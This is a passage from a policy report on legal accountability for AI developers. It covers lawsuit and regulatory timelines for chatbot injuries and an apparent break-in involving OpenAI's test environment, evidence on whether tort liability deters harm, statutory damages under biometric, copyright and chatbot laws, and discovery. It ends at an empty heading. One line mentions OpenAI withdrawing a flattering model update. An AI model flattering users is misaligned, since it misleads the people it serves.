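One column of the table counts days from the death that led to the first chatbot suit, and the other counts days from OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in. Because the first count starts with an injury and the second with public evidence, only rows within the same column can be compared fairly.

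| | Chatbot injuries: days from 28 February 2024 | Hugging Face break-in: days from 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First private suit | 237 (*Garcia*) | 70 (LASST) |
| First company response in the record above | About 237 (Character.AI's protections for minors) | 36 (OpenAI's report on safeguards) |
| First formal step by the FTC | 561 (inquiry into seven companies) | About 71 (investigation of AI developers) |
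| First attorney-general suit against OpenAI | 824 (Florida) | 85 (Iowa, in one count of a wider suit); 118 (California, centred on the break-in) |
| First binding terms for an attorney general | About 610 (OpenAI's restructuring agreement) | None in California's suit |
| First binding law | 673 (California's SB 243) | Already in force (SB 53), but a poor fit |
| First court order for a private plaintiff | 775 (one user's account) | None in LASST's suit |

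Private plaintiffs filed first in both columns, by a wide margin for chatbots, but were again slower to bind a company. An attorney general and a legislature had both imposed obligations before Judge Kahn issued his order, which concerned a single account. The families' suits probably influenced those public measures, as the social media suits did, and the voluntary changes at OpenAI and Character.AI have reached more users than any order. The case for private suits as a fast check on chatbots therefore depends heavily on the publicity and fear of liability they create, since the courts have decided so little.

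All of these intervals seem longer when compared with the pace of AI progress. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks "time horizons", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) estimates that time horizons on the group's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

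At the present rate, California's 118 days from the disclosure to a complaint cover slightly more than one doubling. New York's year between signing the RAISE Act and applying it covers more than three doublings, or roughly a tenfold increase. The EU's 16-month postponement of its main high-risk rules covers about four and a half, or a twentyfold increase. A federal civil case that takes the median 33.7 months to reach trial would span more than nine, a factor of about 650. Nobody knows whether the rate will last that long, and the last figure mainly shows that a company's product at trial may bear little resemblance to the one in the complaint.

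The comparison matters less for chatbots than for agents. A chatbot's danger to a distressed teenager does not rise in step with the length of programming tasks a model can complete, and a jury could still learn a good deal from a two-year-old transcript. But agents that can complete longer tasks can do more before a person checks on them. A court order about the test environment OpenAI used in July 2026 could be obsolete before an appeal ended. A general duty to monitor agents would last longer, whether a judge or a legislature imposed it.

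Only a few of the legal timelines here are short compared with 3.6 months. Judge Kahn took four days. New York will allow 72 hours for an incident report, and California allows 15 days. The two reporting deadlines apply to every large frontier developer, but the reports inform officials after an incident and do not themselves prevent another.

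## Whether lawsuits make products safer: evidence from cars, vaccines and medical care

A quick lawsuit does little for safety unless it changes how the defendant and other companies watching the case behave. Economic theory predicts that it will, provided companies have to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard argument. A company that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h, and that probability falls as x rises. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A company that pays for all the harm it causes bears this total itself, so self-interest leads it to choose the level of care that is best for society.

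Suppose the heater maker expects ten burns from a production run, each costing a family $200,000, and a better thermostat would prevent eight of them for $500,000. If the maker pays for every burn, the thermostat saves it $1.6 million and is worth fitting. If only one victim in fifteen ever gets paid, the thermostat saves it about $107,000, and the maker has no financial reason to fit it. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), add that market pressure and safety regulations might make the maker fit it anyway. In that case lawsuits add little safety.

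### Doctors and hospitals

The one-in-fifteen figure comes from medicine, which has also supplied much of the evidence on deterrence. The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined the records of about 30,000 randomly chosen patients hospitalized in New York in 1984. Treatment caused an injury in 4 per cent of stays, and negligence caused 28 per cent of those injuries, or about one negligent injury in every ninety stays, according to *Prospective monitoring improves outcomes of primary total hip replacement*, a later surgical study. Kessler reports that only one in fifteen of the negligently injured patients received compensation, and that five-sixths of the compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence.

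The first figure may make the courts look more effective than they are. *Big Data and Deterrence* (2015), Nora Freeman Engstrom's review for the legal website Jotwell, says only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue. The two numbers cannot both be right as they stand. Perhaps the one-in-fifteen figure compares all payments, deserved or not, with all negligent injuries. Engstrom adds that most doctors carry insurance and that their premiums rarely depend on their own records, so a careless doctor pays about as much as a careful one.

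These figures describe payments, and doctors might still respond to the fear of a suit. To find out, researchers compare patients before and after a state limits what plaintiffs can win. Kessler and Mark McClellan did this in 1996 for elderly heart patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Caps on damages and similar reforms reduced spending but had no effect on patients' health. The threat of lawsuits had led doctors to provide extra treatment that brought little benefit, which economists call defensive medicine.

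Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied a more drastic limit on lawsuits. Active-duty American service members cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals, although their families can, and anyone can sue over care in a civilian hospital. When the military closed some base hospitals, active-duty patients moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. The comparison suggests that immunity from suits cut inpatient spending by 5 per cent without measurable harm to patients.

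Literature reviews mostly find little evidence that the threat of malpractice suits improves care. Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on reforms that limit malpractice suits and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce spending and generally do not make patients worse off. A hospital association funded their review, and hospitals benefit from such caps.

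Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used hospital records from 1999 to 2010 to compare five states that introduced caps on damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 other states. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, reports from a 2020 version of the paper that after the caps, malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31 per cent and preventable injuries, measured by 22 indicators, rose by 16 per cent. An earlier version had put the rise in injuries at 10 to 15 per cent.

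Engstrom describes the study's weaknesses. Hospital billing records miss many injuries, and something other than the caps may have changed in the five states. The result is also surprising, since insurance protects doctors from most of the cost of their mistakes. But the study follows the same states over time, which is better than simply comparing states with and without caps.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Zabinski and Black found more mistakes after the caps but no rise in deaths, and most of the studies that found no link with liability measured deaths or readmissions. In the review by Mello and colleagues, 15 of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics found no link, and none of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found one. Of 12 studies of other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, five found a significant link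 in some analyses. Liability may therefore prevent errors that injure patients without killing them.

In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with that review, Sage and Underhill suggested another reason for the null results. The review grouped subtle legal changes, which doctors may barely notice, with other measures of risk such as insurance premiums. Needleman, who was arguing for a higher cap in California, adds that malpractice is rare, so small studies can easily miss a real effect. His statistical point is sound, and Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a null result may only mean that an estimate was imprecise.

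The content of the law may matter more than the size of the awards. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, and no decline after states capped awards. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. Their review also covers limits on joint liability, the rule that lets a patient collect the whole award from any one of several defendants. Six results linked these limits to better obstetric care, three showed no effect and none showed harm. One possible reason is that a careless doctor can no longer count on the hospital to pay the doctor's share.

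### The vaccine compensation programme

In the early 1980s, American vaccine makers faced a wave of lawsuits over DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The plaintiffs blamed the pertussis component for convulsions and other neurological illness. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) reports that a dose cost 76 cents in 1975, two cents more than the version without the pertussis component, and that by 1986 liability costs made up nearly 96 per cent of the price.

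Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began on 1 October 1988, because it feared that manufacturers would stop making vaccines. An injured patient must first claim from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. If the illness appears in an official table and began within a set time after the vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the patient must prove that the vaccine caused it. A patient who rejects the decision can still sue the manufacturer, but cannot argue that it failed to warn.

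This was an unusual chance to see what happens when the threat of lawsuits largely disappears but the regulator remains. By 1995 the price of DTP, adjusted for inflation and excluding the tax, had fallen by 34 per cent. The prices of the measles and mumps vaccines, which had also carried high liability costs, fell by 31 and 22 per cent. The prices of two vaccines that had attracted few lawsuits held steady or rose, so a general fall in vaccine prices does not explain the change.

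The evidence on safety is much weaker. The study counted reports of illness after vaccination between 1990 and 2006. Five vaccines introduced before the programme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses, and eight later ones averaged 9.3, a difference that could easily be chance. The study concluded that the programme had not led to more dangerous vaccines. But the reporting system began in 1990, so the study has no figures from before the programme. The system also accepts reports without checking whether the vaccine caused the illness.

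Reports per 100,000 doses can be a badly misleading measure of vaccine safety. A safer version of DTP replaced the original in the mid-1990s, yet the newer vaccine has almost twice the rate of reports (8.4 against 4.4). The study estimated doses from the number of children of the right age, and it appears to have kept counting children for the old vaccine after that vaccine had left the market. The study shows that liability was raising prices, but it therefore leaves open whether liability was also making vaccines safer.

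Philipson and colleagues explain their result with a simple model. If the FDA requires more safety than the fear of lawsuits would produce, removing the threat of lawsuits lowers the price without changing safety. If the FDA requires less, safety can fall. They limit the argument to activities that an agency already oversees.

The programme did compensate people far more cheaply. Before it existed, manufacturers spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a patient. Up to 2009, the programme spent about six cents on patients' lawyers for each dollar of compensation, excluding its own running costs.

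### Cars and small planes

In the 1970s, several places adopted no-fault car insurance, which reduced what careless drivers had to pay and created another natural experiment. Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, while others, using data from American states, found no effect. Sloan and Chepke (2007), in *The Law and Economics of Public Health*, see somewhat clearer evidence of deterrence where the law holds bars responsible for serving minors or obviously drunk customers who then crash. Refusing to serve such customers is a cheap and obvious precaution.

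Those studies concern drivers and bars, and the evidence on car manufacturers is less encouraging. According to Kessler's summary, Graham argued in 1991 that liability can discourage improvements to long-lived products. A court may treat a new design as an admission that the old one was defective, while the old cars are still on the road. The same year, Peter Huber and Robert Litan published case studies of cars, aviation, drugs and chemicals. They wrote that "the documented direct linkages between liability and safety thus far are weak". They thought regulation and bad publicity mattered much more in most industries. This judgment came from case studies, so it does not measure how much each contributed.

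Liability for small planes may even have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, which they blame for a 90 per cent fall in sales. Pilots kept flying older planes or built their own, which crash more often. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Lawsuits are less to blame for that rise if something else, such as weak demand, also reduced sales.

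In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used that age limit to study how accidents changed. According to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent, mainly because owners flew a little less and in different ways. This is consistent with Shavell's theory, in which a victim who expects full compensation has less financial reason to be careful. But the planes had been built long before, so the study cannot show how liability affects the design of new ones.

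### Medical devices and the effect of publicity

Sloan and Chepke wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet shown whether suing the makers of drugs and medical devices improved public health. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have since found some evidence that it does, summarised in the Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024). Devices that companies introduced after litigation had fewer and less severe reported adverse events than earlier devices, according to an update of the brief (Cato Institute, 2024). The text of patents also suggested that the companies had shifted research towards safety. Litigation reduced the number of new products only temporarily, and only in the categories involved in the suits.

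Lawsuits may not have caused all of this link between litigation and safety. A serious fault in a device brings complaints from doctors and questions from the FDA as well as lawsuits, and any of these could prompt a better design. Publicity can also lead to safer products. In late 2009 the American media reported widely that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. The same economists, Galasso and Luo, found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* that makers of such equipment then developed more technology to reduce the risk and brought more new products to market. In *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, they add that doctors had underestimated the radiation before the accidents and became much more aware of it afterwards. Better-informed customers can reward safer products even without lawsuits.

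### Do agency rules do better?

Agencies should face the same test, because a rule can also fail to reduce harm, as OSHA's early asbestos limit did. One way to measure what an agency adds is to study what happens when it works faster. In a separate paper, Philipson and Sun studied laws that made drug companies pay fees to the FDA in return for faster reviews. They estimated the benefit to patients and companies at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the cost in reduced drug safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. On these figures, the slower reviews may have prevented some harm, but not enough to justify the delay. The estimates do not measure the value of having a review at all, which the thalidomide case suggests can be very high.

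Regulation has a clearer advantage when nobody can identify the victims. Dewees (1992), in *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation*, gives the example of a pollutant that raises a town's lung cancer rate by a third, say from 30 cases to 40. The pollutant caused ten of the 40 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular patient's cancer is 25 per cent. Courts normally require more than 50 per cent, so all 40 patients would lose. An agency can limit the pollutant without knowing which ten patients it harmed.

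Dewees, David Duff and Michael Trebilcock later compared lawsuits and regulation more broadly in a 1996 review of how well each system compensates victims and deters harm. Kessler places the review in a literature that was mostly skeptical of lawsuits. That literature predates the work on malpractice caps and medical devices that supports the view that lawsuits deter harm.

### Why the effects are hard to separate

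Lawsuits, rules and publicity tend to come at the same time, often because of the same accident, as they did before Character.AI restricted minors. A study that counted only the lawsuits would credit them with the effects of all three. Safety may also have been improving already, as British asbestos use suggests, since it fell without many lawsuits.

Dangerous products attract lawsuits, so a simple comparison may show more injuries where there is more litigation, even if the suits reduce harm. Lawsuits can also change how many injuries are recorded. Publicity about a suit may lead more people to report injuries, while doctors who fear being sued may hide their mistakes. And if a verdict against one company makes its competitors more careful, comparing the company with those competitors will understate the verdict's effect.

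The more convincing studies use a change in liability that affects only some people, such as the damage caps in five states. But even these studies measure the effect of a small change to an existing system, so they can't show how much less safe products and medical care would be if nobody had ever been able to sue.

### What could carry over to frontier developers

Of these groups, medical-device makers seem most similar to frontier developers. Both choose a design and can change it in the next product, whereas a doctor makes separate decisions about each patient. A large developer can also pay in full for individual deaths, though not necessarily for a catastrophe, and it can trace the cost to its own decisions, which insured doctors mostly cannot do. If liability deters at all, it should deter such a company more than a doctor.

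The vaccine results do not justify exempting AI companies from lawsuits, because they depend on an agency that checks every vaccine before sale. No American agency checks frontier models this way. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety plan but does not set a minimum level of safety. In Philipson and colleagues' model, removing liability could make products less safe when there is no such minimum.

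The small-plane result probably does not apply to AI either. Pilots could reduce their risk by flying less, but a teenager in crisis is not weighing future compensation when talking to a chatbot, and Hugging Face could not control OpenAI's tests. Graham's worry about old designs also matters less for chatbots, because the developer can withdraw an old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Lawsuits can add less when the public is already paying close attention. User complaints were enough to make OpenAI withdraw its flattering update, and publicity alone may have been enough to improve CT scanners. But customers cannot see faults in a company's tests, so they may never complain about them.

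All of this will be hard to test for AI. There are only a few frontier developers, and each generally offers the same model in every state, so researchers cannot compare states as they did for malpractice caps. In the five states Zabinski and Black studied, care worsened only gradually, over several years, after the states capped damages. An AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

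## Statutory damages: fixed sums for each violation

Many victims never sue because their loss is small or they cannot put a figure on it, which weakens a company's financial reason to take care. A legislature can change this by providing for statutory damages, a fixed sum that the company owes the plaintiff for each violation. The plaintiff does not have to prove how much they lost.

Statutory damages differ from compensation, which is supposed to equal the loss, and from punitive damages, which depend on how badly the company behaved. Civil penalties can also be a fixed sum per violation, but they go to the state.

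Suppose a voice assistant keeps recordings of its users without the consent a statute requires. A user who sues for negligence has to show a loss, and the recording may not have caused one. Even if she could prove a loss of $30, hardly any lawyer would take the case. Statutory damages of $1,000, plus her legal fees, remove both obstacles. She must still prove the violation, which can be the hardest part if the company hides what it does.

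### The arithmetic for a million users

Suppose the assistant has a million users. A proper consent screen would cost the company $10 million in engineering and lost sign-ups, and the company estimates a one-in-ten chance that anyone will discover the recordings.

| | Total owed after discovery | Expected cost at one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages of $1,000 per user | $1 billion | $100 million |
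| Compensation, with no provable loss | Nothing | Nothing |
| Civil penalty capped at $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |

Only the statutory damages make the consent screen worth its price, and that result assumes a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of all users. If instead only one user in a hundred sues, each individually, total damages fall to $10 million and the expected cost to $1 million, so the company saves money by leaving the screen out. Total damages also depend on what counts as one violation. In a class action, at $1,000 per recording and 100 recordings per user, the company would owe $100 billion.

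### The Illinois biometric law

Illinois has tested how powerful statutory damages can be and how violations should be counted. The Illinois General Assembly passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and left customers wondering who would get their data. The Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. Its section on lawsuits, *740 ILCS 14/20*, lets a plaintiff recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are greater, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation.

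Three Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015 over a feature that scanned faces in photographs and suggested names for them. Facebook eventually settled for $650 million, according to Enzuzo, a privacy-software company. About 1.6 million of the nearly seven million class members claimed a share, and they received roughly $400 each. At the lowest statutory rate of $1,000 per person, the whole class would have been owed almost $7 billion, about ten times the settlement.

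Facebook also changed its conduct. In November 2021, eight months after a judge approved the settlement, the company said it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit may have been only one reason. The evidence that a lawsuit changed a company's conduct is more direct for Clearview AI, which built a face-search tool from billions of online photographs. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the Illinois law in May 2020. Two years later, the company agreed to a court-enforceable nationwide ban on selling most private companies access to its database. Private plaintiffs have not yet won a comparable public, binding restriction on a product in the litigation over social media design.

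Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state first used the law in February 2022, when it sued Meta, three months after the company had announced the deletion. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion. Private plaintiffs in Illinois sued almost seven years earlier and settled about four years earlier, though Texas got more than twice the money. This comparison is better evidence for the speed of private lawsuits than anything in the history of tobacco or opioids. But the Illinois plaintiffs needed a legislature to act first, and seven years passed between the Act and the Facebook suit.

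The same Act also shows how statutory damages can overreach. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her finger to use the company's computers and see her pay slips. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan without proper consent created a separate claim, as Jenner & Block's *Illinois Supreme Court Rules That A BIPA Claim Accrues With Each Scan* (2023) explains. National Law Review put White Castle's possible damages at $17 billion. The class had fewer than 10,000 employees, so that would have been more than $1.7 million each, in a case that did not involve stolen fingerprints. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million.

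White Castle and its supporters had warned of "annihilative liability", a phrase quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*. The Illinois legislature responded within eighteen months. Since 2 August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's data by the same method commits one violation, for which that person can recover once. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769* also allows consent by electronic signature, which makes compliance cheaper.

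In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to pending cases, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports. One plaintiff, a worker suing the Union Pacific railway, alleged about 1,500 scans. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his potential damages at up to $7.5 million if each scan counted separately. He can now recover at most $5,000, unless he proves a larger loss. Illinois state courts may disagree, since the federal ruling does not bind them.

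The amendment leaves plenty of deterrence, since a company that scans a million people without consent still faces at least $1 billion in damages. The amendment only stopped damages from being multiplied by the number of scans, which reflected how often employees clocked in more than how much harm they suffered.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Statutory damages have also led to the largest known payment by an AI developer to private plaintiffs. In August 2024 three authors, including Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the company could train its models on books it had bought lawfully, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The remaining dispute was over books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in August 2025,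 a year after the authors sued, and a new judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

Copyright law sets statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, with an ordinary minimum of $750. The settlement approved in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees. Compensation for one lost $20 sale per work would have come to less than $10 million. Statutory damages would have totaled $362 million at $750 per work and more than $72 billion at $150,000, and few companies would let a jury choose an amount in that range.

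The settlement changed much less about how Anthropic works. The company must destroy the pirated files, but it told the court that they were not in the training data of any model it had sold. It had also begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. Some authors asked for a licensing scheme, credit in Claude's answers, or the deletion of models, but the court held that these requests went beyond the settlement. The agreement covers only past conduct, and authors can still sue over what the models produce. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the settlement sets no precedent for other developers. Several people have appealed the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

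*Bartz* is evidence that private plaintiffs can get a very large sum from a frontier developer quickly, but it concerned how the company acquired books, not whether its products were dangerous. The violations were also unusually easy to count because the court had a list of the books, and a case about a dangerous model would have no such list. Each book on it had a copyright registration and a standard book number, and Anthropic had either downloaded the book or not.

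### California's chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies statutory damages to "companion chatbots", which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material.

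A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can seek an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law has no civil penalties, as Daily Journal notes, so it relies mainly on private plaintiffs. The fixed sum is irrelevant for a family whose child has died, since their actual damages would be far larger, but it matters more for a teenager who suffered some distress and has no medical bills.

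California's law does not say how to count violations. A teenager who used a chatbot for six hours a day for a year would have missed about 730 reminders if the chatbot never gave any. Damages could be $1,000 if that counts as one violation, or $730,000 if each missed reminder counts separately. Illinois had fixed the same problem more than a year before California passed its law.

Only one reported suit so far seems to rely on SB 243. Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reports that Nadeze Connelly is suing over sexually explicit role-play that her nine-year-old daughter accessed on the app PolyBuzz, which allegedly did not check the girl's age. The article, published on 4 December, refers only to "California's new chatbot law". This is most likely SB 243, because the main duties in the state's newer chatbot law start in July 2027. A single suit in eleven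 months suggests that $1,000 per violation has not attracted many lawyers, although they may be waiting to see how courts count violations.

The newer law, SB 1119, replaces SB 243's duties towards minors with broader ones, including risk assessments and independent audits. According to the bill summary published by CalMatters (2026), a child can sue only over actual harm, while certain public prosecutors can also enforce the law. *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a June draft that would have let prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Under that draft, families could have sought actual and punitive damages, but not these fixed sums. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the final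 law.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different law for social media on the same day. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2* (2026), a large platform that carelessly injures a child owes $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages if that is more. The cap per child prevents a total like White Castle's. The law increases what a family can win but doesn't make winning much easier, because the family must still prove that the platform was careless and that it caused the injury, which are the hardest parts of a social media case.

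### Limits on suing over a violation

Congress can give people a right to $1,000 when a company violates a law, but a federal court will not award it to someone the violation did not harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent false reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that those 1,853 people had suffered a concrete injury and could recover damages, but that the other 6,332 could not, because the error had stayed in the company's files.

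Violations of the same statute can fall on either side of this line. In 2020 a federal appeals court let a woman sue in federal court under the Illinois law over a vending machine that had taken her fingerprint without proper consent. It did not let her sue there over the company's failure to publish its policy on keeping data, because the company owed that duty to the public at large. State courts can follow more generous rules on who may sue, and many biometric cases have gone there.

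Very large totals raise a separate constitutional problem. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that a statutory sum violates due process if it is wildly out of proportion to the offence, but it allowed a $75 award for a 66-cent overcharge on a train fare. A class action can multiply a sum like that by a million. In 2022 a federal appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award against a marketing company, ViSalus, for 1.85 million automated phone calls at $500 each. The judge in *Bartz* cited the same risk as a reason for authors to accept the settlement.

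Judges may also have discretion to award less. In the first Illinois biometric case to reach a jury, the judge threw out damages of $228 million against the railway BNSF, set automatically at $5,000 for each of 45,600 truck drivers, because the jury should have decided the amount. The law firm Vedder Price (2026) thinks the Union Pacific ruling strengthens defendants' argument for such discretion.

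For ordinary users, contract terms are often a bigger obstacle to suing than the Constitution. Many companies' terms of service require private arbitration and forbid class actions. In 2011 the Supreme Court held, in a case over about $30 of sales tax on a mobile phone, that states cannot refuse to enforce such terms merely because customers would have no practical way to sue alone. With these terms, the company in the worked example could face a few thousand separate claims instead of a billion-dollar risk. The California social media law voids any waiver of its damages, but that probably does not invalidate an arbitration clause, because an arbitrator can award the same damages and federal law overrides state rules hostile to arbitration.

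Lawyers have partly countered arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, because the company must usually pay a fee for each. In 2020 Judge Alsup ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers after it refused to pay the fees. Arbitration clauses also generally bind only people who accepted the terms. The writers who sued in *Bartz* had no contract with Anthropic over the pirated books. A bystander whom a user harmed with a chatbot's help would likewise have no contract with the chatbot's developer.

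Finally, fixed sums reward suits over trivial breaches. In 2003 Congress required shops to leave card expiry dates off printed receipts and set damages of $100 to $1,000 for wilful violations. Customers then filed hundreds of suits against shops that had shortened the card number, as the law required, but printed the date. In 2008 Congress cancelled liability for those past mistakes after finding that a thief could not use the date without the full card number. Illinois and Congress both corrected their laws only after companies had spent years in court.

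### Countable violations for a frontier developer

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets the public sue a frontier developer for breaking its safety duties; the state attorney general collects the penalties. A legislature that wanted to add private suits with statutory damages would need to define violations that a court could count without deciding how dangerous a model is.

A late incident report is the simplest violation, because the deadline is a number of days and the damages could rise with each day of delay. But California keeps these reports out of public records, so outsiders would rarely learn that one was late. Skipping a promised test is more closely connected with danger. If a developer's published framework promises a test for help with biological weapons before each release, a court can ask whether the developer ran it, though it is much harder to judge whether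 the test was any good. A breach of any other promise in the framework could also count, although a promise like "we will apply appropriate safeguards" is too vague for a plaintiff to measure compliance.

The size of the sum matters as much as the definition. Suppose a test costs $5 million, including the delay to the release, and outsiders discover one omission in four. The developer saves money by skipping the test unless the penalty for a discovered omission exceeds $20 million. A penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of only $250,000. A penalty of $1,000 per user can be far too large, since a developer with 100 million American users could owe $100 billion for a single late form. A sensible statute would charge a large amount for each omitted test or each day a form is late, regardless of the number of users.

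Supporters of private enforcement can point to Texas, where a strict biometric law went unused for over twelve years because only one office could enforce it. An attorney general may lack staff or technical advice, or may not want to upset a large local employer. Unlike an ordinary injury claim, a private suit over a skipped test could also begin before the model hurts anyone. A developer would find it harder to skip a test quietly if it knew its own employees could sue.

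The main objection is that developers write their own frameworks, so if every specific promise creates a liability, their lawyers will remove the specific promises. A company may also report late because it is still trying to find out what happened, and the threat of private suits could make engineers reluctant to record incidents. Plaintiffs' lawyers would look for the breaches that are easiest to prove, as they did with receipts, and those breaches may have little to do with catastrophe. After *TransUnion*, most of these suits would have to go to state courts, because an omitted test does not by itself injure any particular user.

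American environmental law avoids some of these problems. Under the Clean Water Act, private groups can sue a factory that exceeds its pollution permit, but they must give 60 days' notice, they cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently, and the penalties go to the Treasury. Much of the evidence comes from reports that the factories must file. In one South Carolina case, the court fined a waste plant $405,800 for exceeding its mercury limit 489 times, or about $830 per violation.

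Those rules leave less room for suits brought only for money, and they work because a regulator has already set the limit in each permit. Frontier AI developers, however, set most of their own limits. Until a legislature or agency specifies which tests are compulsory, it would be safest to allow private suits only over missed reporting deadlines and failures to run tests that the developer had named in advance. The law would also have to require developers to keep naming tests.

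## Discovery: what lawsuits bring to light

To sue over a skipped safety test, a plaintiff must first learn that the company skipped it, and the proof is usually in the company's own files. Discovery gives the plaintiff access to those files. Some supporters of litigation value discovery more than the damages, because documents from one case can alert regulators, customers and other victims to a shared danger.

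### How a company's files become public

Discovery can legally begin before the judge rules on a motion to dismiss, but many judges postpone it, so a plaintiff often has to survive that motion first. Since two Supreme Court rulings in 2007 and 2009, a complaint in federal court has had to state facts that make the claim plausible, which is hard when the defendant holds the facts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had this problem when it accused OpenAI of getting trade secrets from former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the case for good. xAI had rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

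Chatbot users and their families start with more evidence because they often have records of the conversations. Before any discovery, the woman who sued over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT alleged that OpenAI has a special flag for mass-casualty weapons that it had never mentioned in public.

The plaintiff then requests documents by category, such as every email about a thermostat, and the company objects to requests it considers irrelevant or too expensive to search for. If they can't agree, a judge decides. In Apple's trade-secret case against OpenAI, a judge granted Apple testimony from OpenAI employees and some of the documents it wanted in October 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026). A company can also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice.

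The lawyers then take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath. Federal rules usually limit each deposition to seven hours. The witness's own lawyer can object, but the witness must normally answer anyway, unless the lawyer claims the answer is privileged.

The public has not yet seen any of the documents at this point. The two sides usually agree on a protective order, which a judge signs, and each then marks its documents "confidential" so that only the lawyers, their experts and a few others may read them. The public can get access more easily once someone attaches the documents to an important motion or shows them to a jury, because it has a presumptive right to see what a court relies on. The company then has to give the judge specific reasons to keep them sealed. If the case settles before that, the documents will probably stay secret.

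### Asbestos, tobacco, PFOA and the ignition switch

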